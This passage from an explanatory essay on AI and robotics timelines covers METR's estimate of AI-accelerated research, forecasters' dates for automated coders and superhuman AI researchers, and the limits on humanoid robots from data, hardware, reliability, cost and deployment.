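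According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3-fold or 3-fold. It measured a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, but only 1.4-fold when it included models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

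Research on robots would speed up less, because robots have to be tested in real time. Suppose a better learning method is three years away at the old pace of research, and half of that time goes on thinking and programming and half on trials with real robots. If AI makes the first half 1.7 times as fast, the total is

3 × (0.5/1.7 + 0.5) ≈ 2.4 years

Without the trials, it would be about 1.8 years. If AI did all the thinking and programming instantly, the trials would still take a year and a half, unless simulation could replace some of them.

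A method that needs a tenth as much data would still remove 3.3 doublings from the projection. That brings the date forward by 1.7 years if the stock of data doubles every six months, and by 3.3 years if it doubles annually. Better methods and more data can therefore both shorten the wait, whichever is the limit today.

### The same three cases for computer agents

For an agent that works on a computer, data mostly means tasks to practise on, and developers can buy those quickly. At $2,000 each, a billion dollars pays for half a million tasks. The exception is work that can be scored only by its real results. If a project takes a year to show whether it succeeded, developers can run many projects side by side, but ten successive rounds of practice still take ten years, however much they spend. A data limit would therefore delay agents that run companies much more than agents that fix software.

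If compute is the limit, more chips would help software agents almost immediately, because a new data centre can run more practice attempts the day it opens. Robots would benefit as quickly only from practice that works in simulation.

Computer agents and robots differ most when methods are the main limit. AI research is done on a computer, so an agent that gets better at it can help to build its successor. A robot that gets better at folding towels does not directly help to build a better robot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR as having seen no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. If methods are the main limit on computer agents, their arrival date could quickly move earlier, with little warning.

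### What forecasters expect

Forecasters have already moved their dates for agents several times in 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in the spring that its forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An automated coder has arrived when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

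The November update went further, mainly because of METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

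Their simple extrapolations mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and a fuller model adjusted to fit METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods extend recent trends at Anthropic. The dates also assume no major deliberate slowdown, though the group wants one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities involved are getting harder to measure, which will make later forecasts harder to check.

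All but one of the "ChatGPT moment" dates below come from the forum in Shanghai that AgiBot and Maniformer hosted. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, gave the other at the 2026 World Robot Conference. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics gave his forecast to MIT Technology Review. The last robot forecast, which runs to 1 January 2036, is from Brooks's *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*.

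| Forecaster | What should happen | When | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao Maoqing, AgiBot | Robots' "ChatGPT moment", as defined above | 2028 | Yes |
| Zhao Zihao, Sunday Robotics | "ChatGPT moment" | By 2029 | Yes |
| Zhang Zhengyou, Tencent | "ChatGPT moment" | 2029–2031 | Yes |
| Ma Yecheng, Dyna Robotics | "ChatGPT moment" | 2030 | Yes |
| Ren Zhiyi, Physical Intelligence | "ChatGPT moment" | 2030–2031 | Yes |
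| Danfei Xu, Georgia Tech | "ChatGPT moment" | 2031 | Yes |
| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | "ChatGPT moment" | 2028–2029, or 2031–2036 if progress is poor | Yes |
| Jonathan Hurst, Agility Robotics | Robots do useful work in homes | About 2036 | Yes |
| Rodney Brooks | Humanoids stay too unsafe to be near people without new mechanical designs | Through 2035 | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | No |
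| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No |

Goldberg's 100,000 years doesn't belong in the table, because Goldberg didn't mean it as a forecast.

The robot forecasts differ less than their dates suggest. A robot that completes three quarters of common tasks could exist in 2030 and still be too unreliable to do useful work in a home until 2036. The earliest dates came from the heads of companies with a commercial interest in the technology, while the one academic on the panel gave the latest single date. Hurst has a commercial interest too, since his company sells robots to warehouses and factories rather than families. However, before joining Physical Intelligence and seeing its work from the inside, Ren had expected the wait to be ten years. The change in Ren's forecast is some evidence of faster progress, though the new job may also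 have influenced it.

Some earlier predictions have failed or are about to. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, predicted in January 2026 that humanoids would reach human-level ability that year. In October, the 1X Neo, a $20,000 home robot, still needed a remote operator for most tasks.

### Would enough data be enough?

Hurst calls the idea that more training data is the answer "fundamentally flawed", according to *Media Monitor*. The article also reports that today's best robots can do complex tasks they have seen before but will very probably fail at anything outside their training data.

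One test from Physical Intelligence shows how hard it is to tell whether a robot is generalizing or drawing on related training data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes early signs that the model can combine separately learned skills to do something new. In one example, the robot nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. But according to *Media Monitor*, Physical Intelligence then discovered that the robot's training had included a little related material, which could explain why the attempt came so close. That makes the result less surprising, but it also suggests that a small amount of relevant data can help a lot.

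Better data can't overcome the physical limits of robot hands, however. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) notes that some robot hands have as many as 27 independent movements, slightly more than a human hand, and that some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a fingertip. But no robot hand combines human flexibility, strength and sensitivity, and none of those sensors survives heavy use. A policy that has learned to rely on touch will start failing when the sensors wear out, however much data it was trained on.

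Levine is more optimistic about hardware. He thinks existing machines are good enough in many respects, and that the main difficulty is getting robots to make good decisions. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded at tasks with keys and peanut butter using only cameras and pincers, which supports his view for single tasks. Newman's objection matters more for a robot that has to do such tasks all day for years.

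Newman also points out that robots need to know about the place where they work. A care-home robot has to know where staff keep the supplies, and whether a resident's uneven step is normal or a sign of an approaching fall. A general dataset can teach it what a fall looks like, but it has to learn each resident's usual walk on site, after delivery.

Levine worries most about reliability. A chatbot's user can rephrase a request until the answer is good enough, but a robot that needs constant supervision saves little work. Even Yao's 100 million hours would leave a robot failing at one in every four or five common tasks. If failures then fell at the rate calculated from Xiaomi's results, going from 80% success to 95% would take about 100 times as much data, or another 6.6 doublings. Getting that data would take as long as the wait for the first 100 million hours. Levine instead expects this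 improvement to come from reinforcement learning, with robots practising on their own.

Robots can already be very reliable on a fixed task. AgiBot reports that its robots completed nearly 65,000 operations over six days on an electronics production line in Nanchang with a 99.99% success rate, or about six or seven failures. Dyna Robotics says one of its robots folded more than 800 napkins in 24 hours without help, taking nearly two minutes per napkin. Both companies chose what to report, and there are far fewer surprises on a production line than in a kitchen.

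Even 99.99% reliability may not be safe enough near people. A robot that hands things to care-home residents 200 times a day would still make a mistake every 50 days on average. Most would be harmless, but a few might spill hot coffee on someone. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes an imagined 2036 in which humanoids help in crowded care homes, and argues that this will remain fiction unless robots become safe. Brooks's prediction goes further, implying that better models won't be enough without new mechanical designs.

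Cost also depends partly on reliability. *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* (Black, 2026), a Bloomberg column about Agility's stock-market listing in November, finds that the company's robots now charge faster and work longer between charges, but that their relatively high price still limits adoption. The purchase price may not be the largest expense, though. A $20,000 robot that works 2,000 hours a year for three years costs about $3.30 an hour, before repairs and electricity. If it needs a remote operator paid $15 an hour, the operator costs more than four times as much as the robot. If one operator could look after ten robots, that would add only $1.50 an hour to the cost of each, but the robots would have to need help only rarely.

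Once capable robots exist, they still have to be widely deployed. Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people confuse the time it takes to develop a technology with the time it takes to deploy it. He estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and that software takes 20 or more years to reach wide use. He says hardware takes longer, and that reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of large-scale use. His main example is the driverless car, which he first saw demonstrated in a talk in 1987 and which is still rare on American roads.

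When a reader suggested that these cycles are getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. The shipment figures partly support the reader. The estimate of 16,500 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 is 347% higher than a year earlier, equivalent to doubling about every five and a half months. Manufacturers can evidently build robots quickly. But many of the machines are for research or show, so the growth is weak evidence of how soon robots will do ordinary work.
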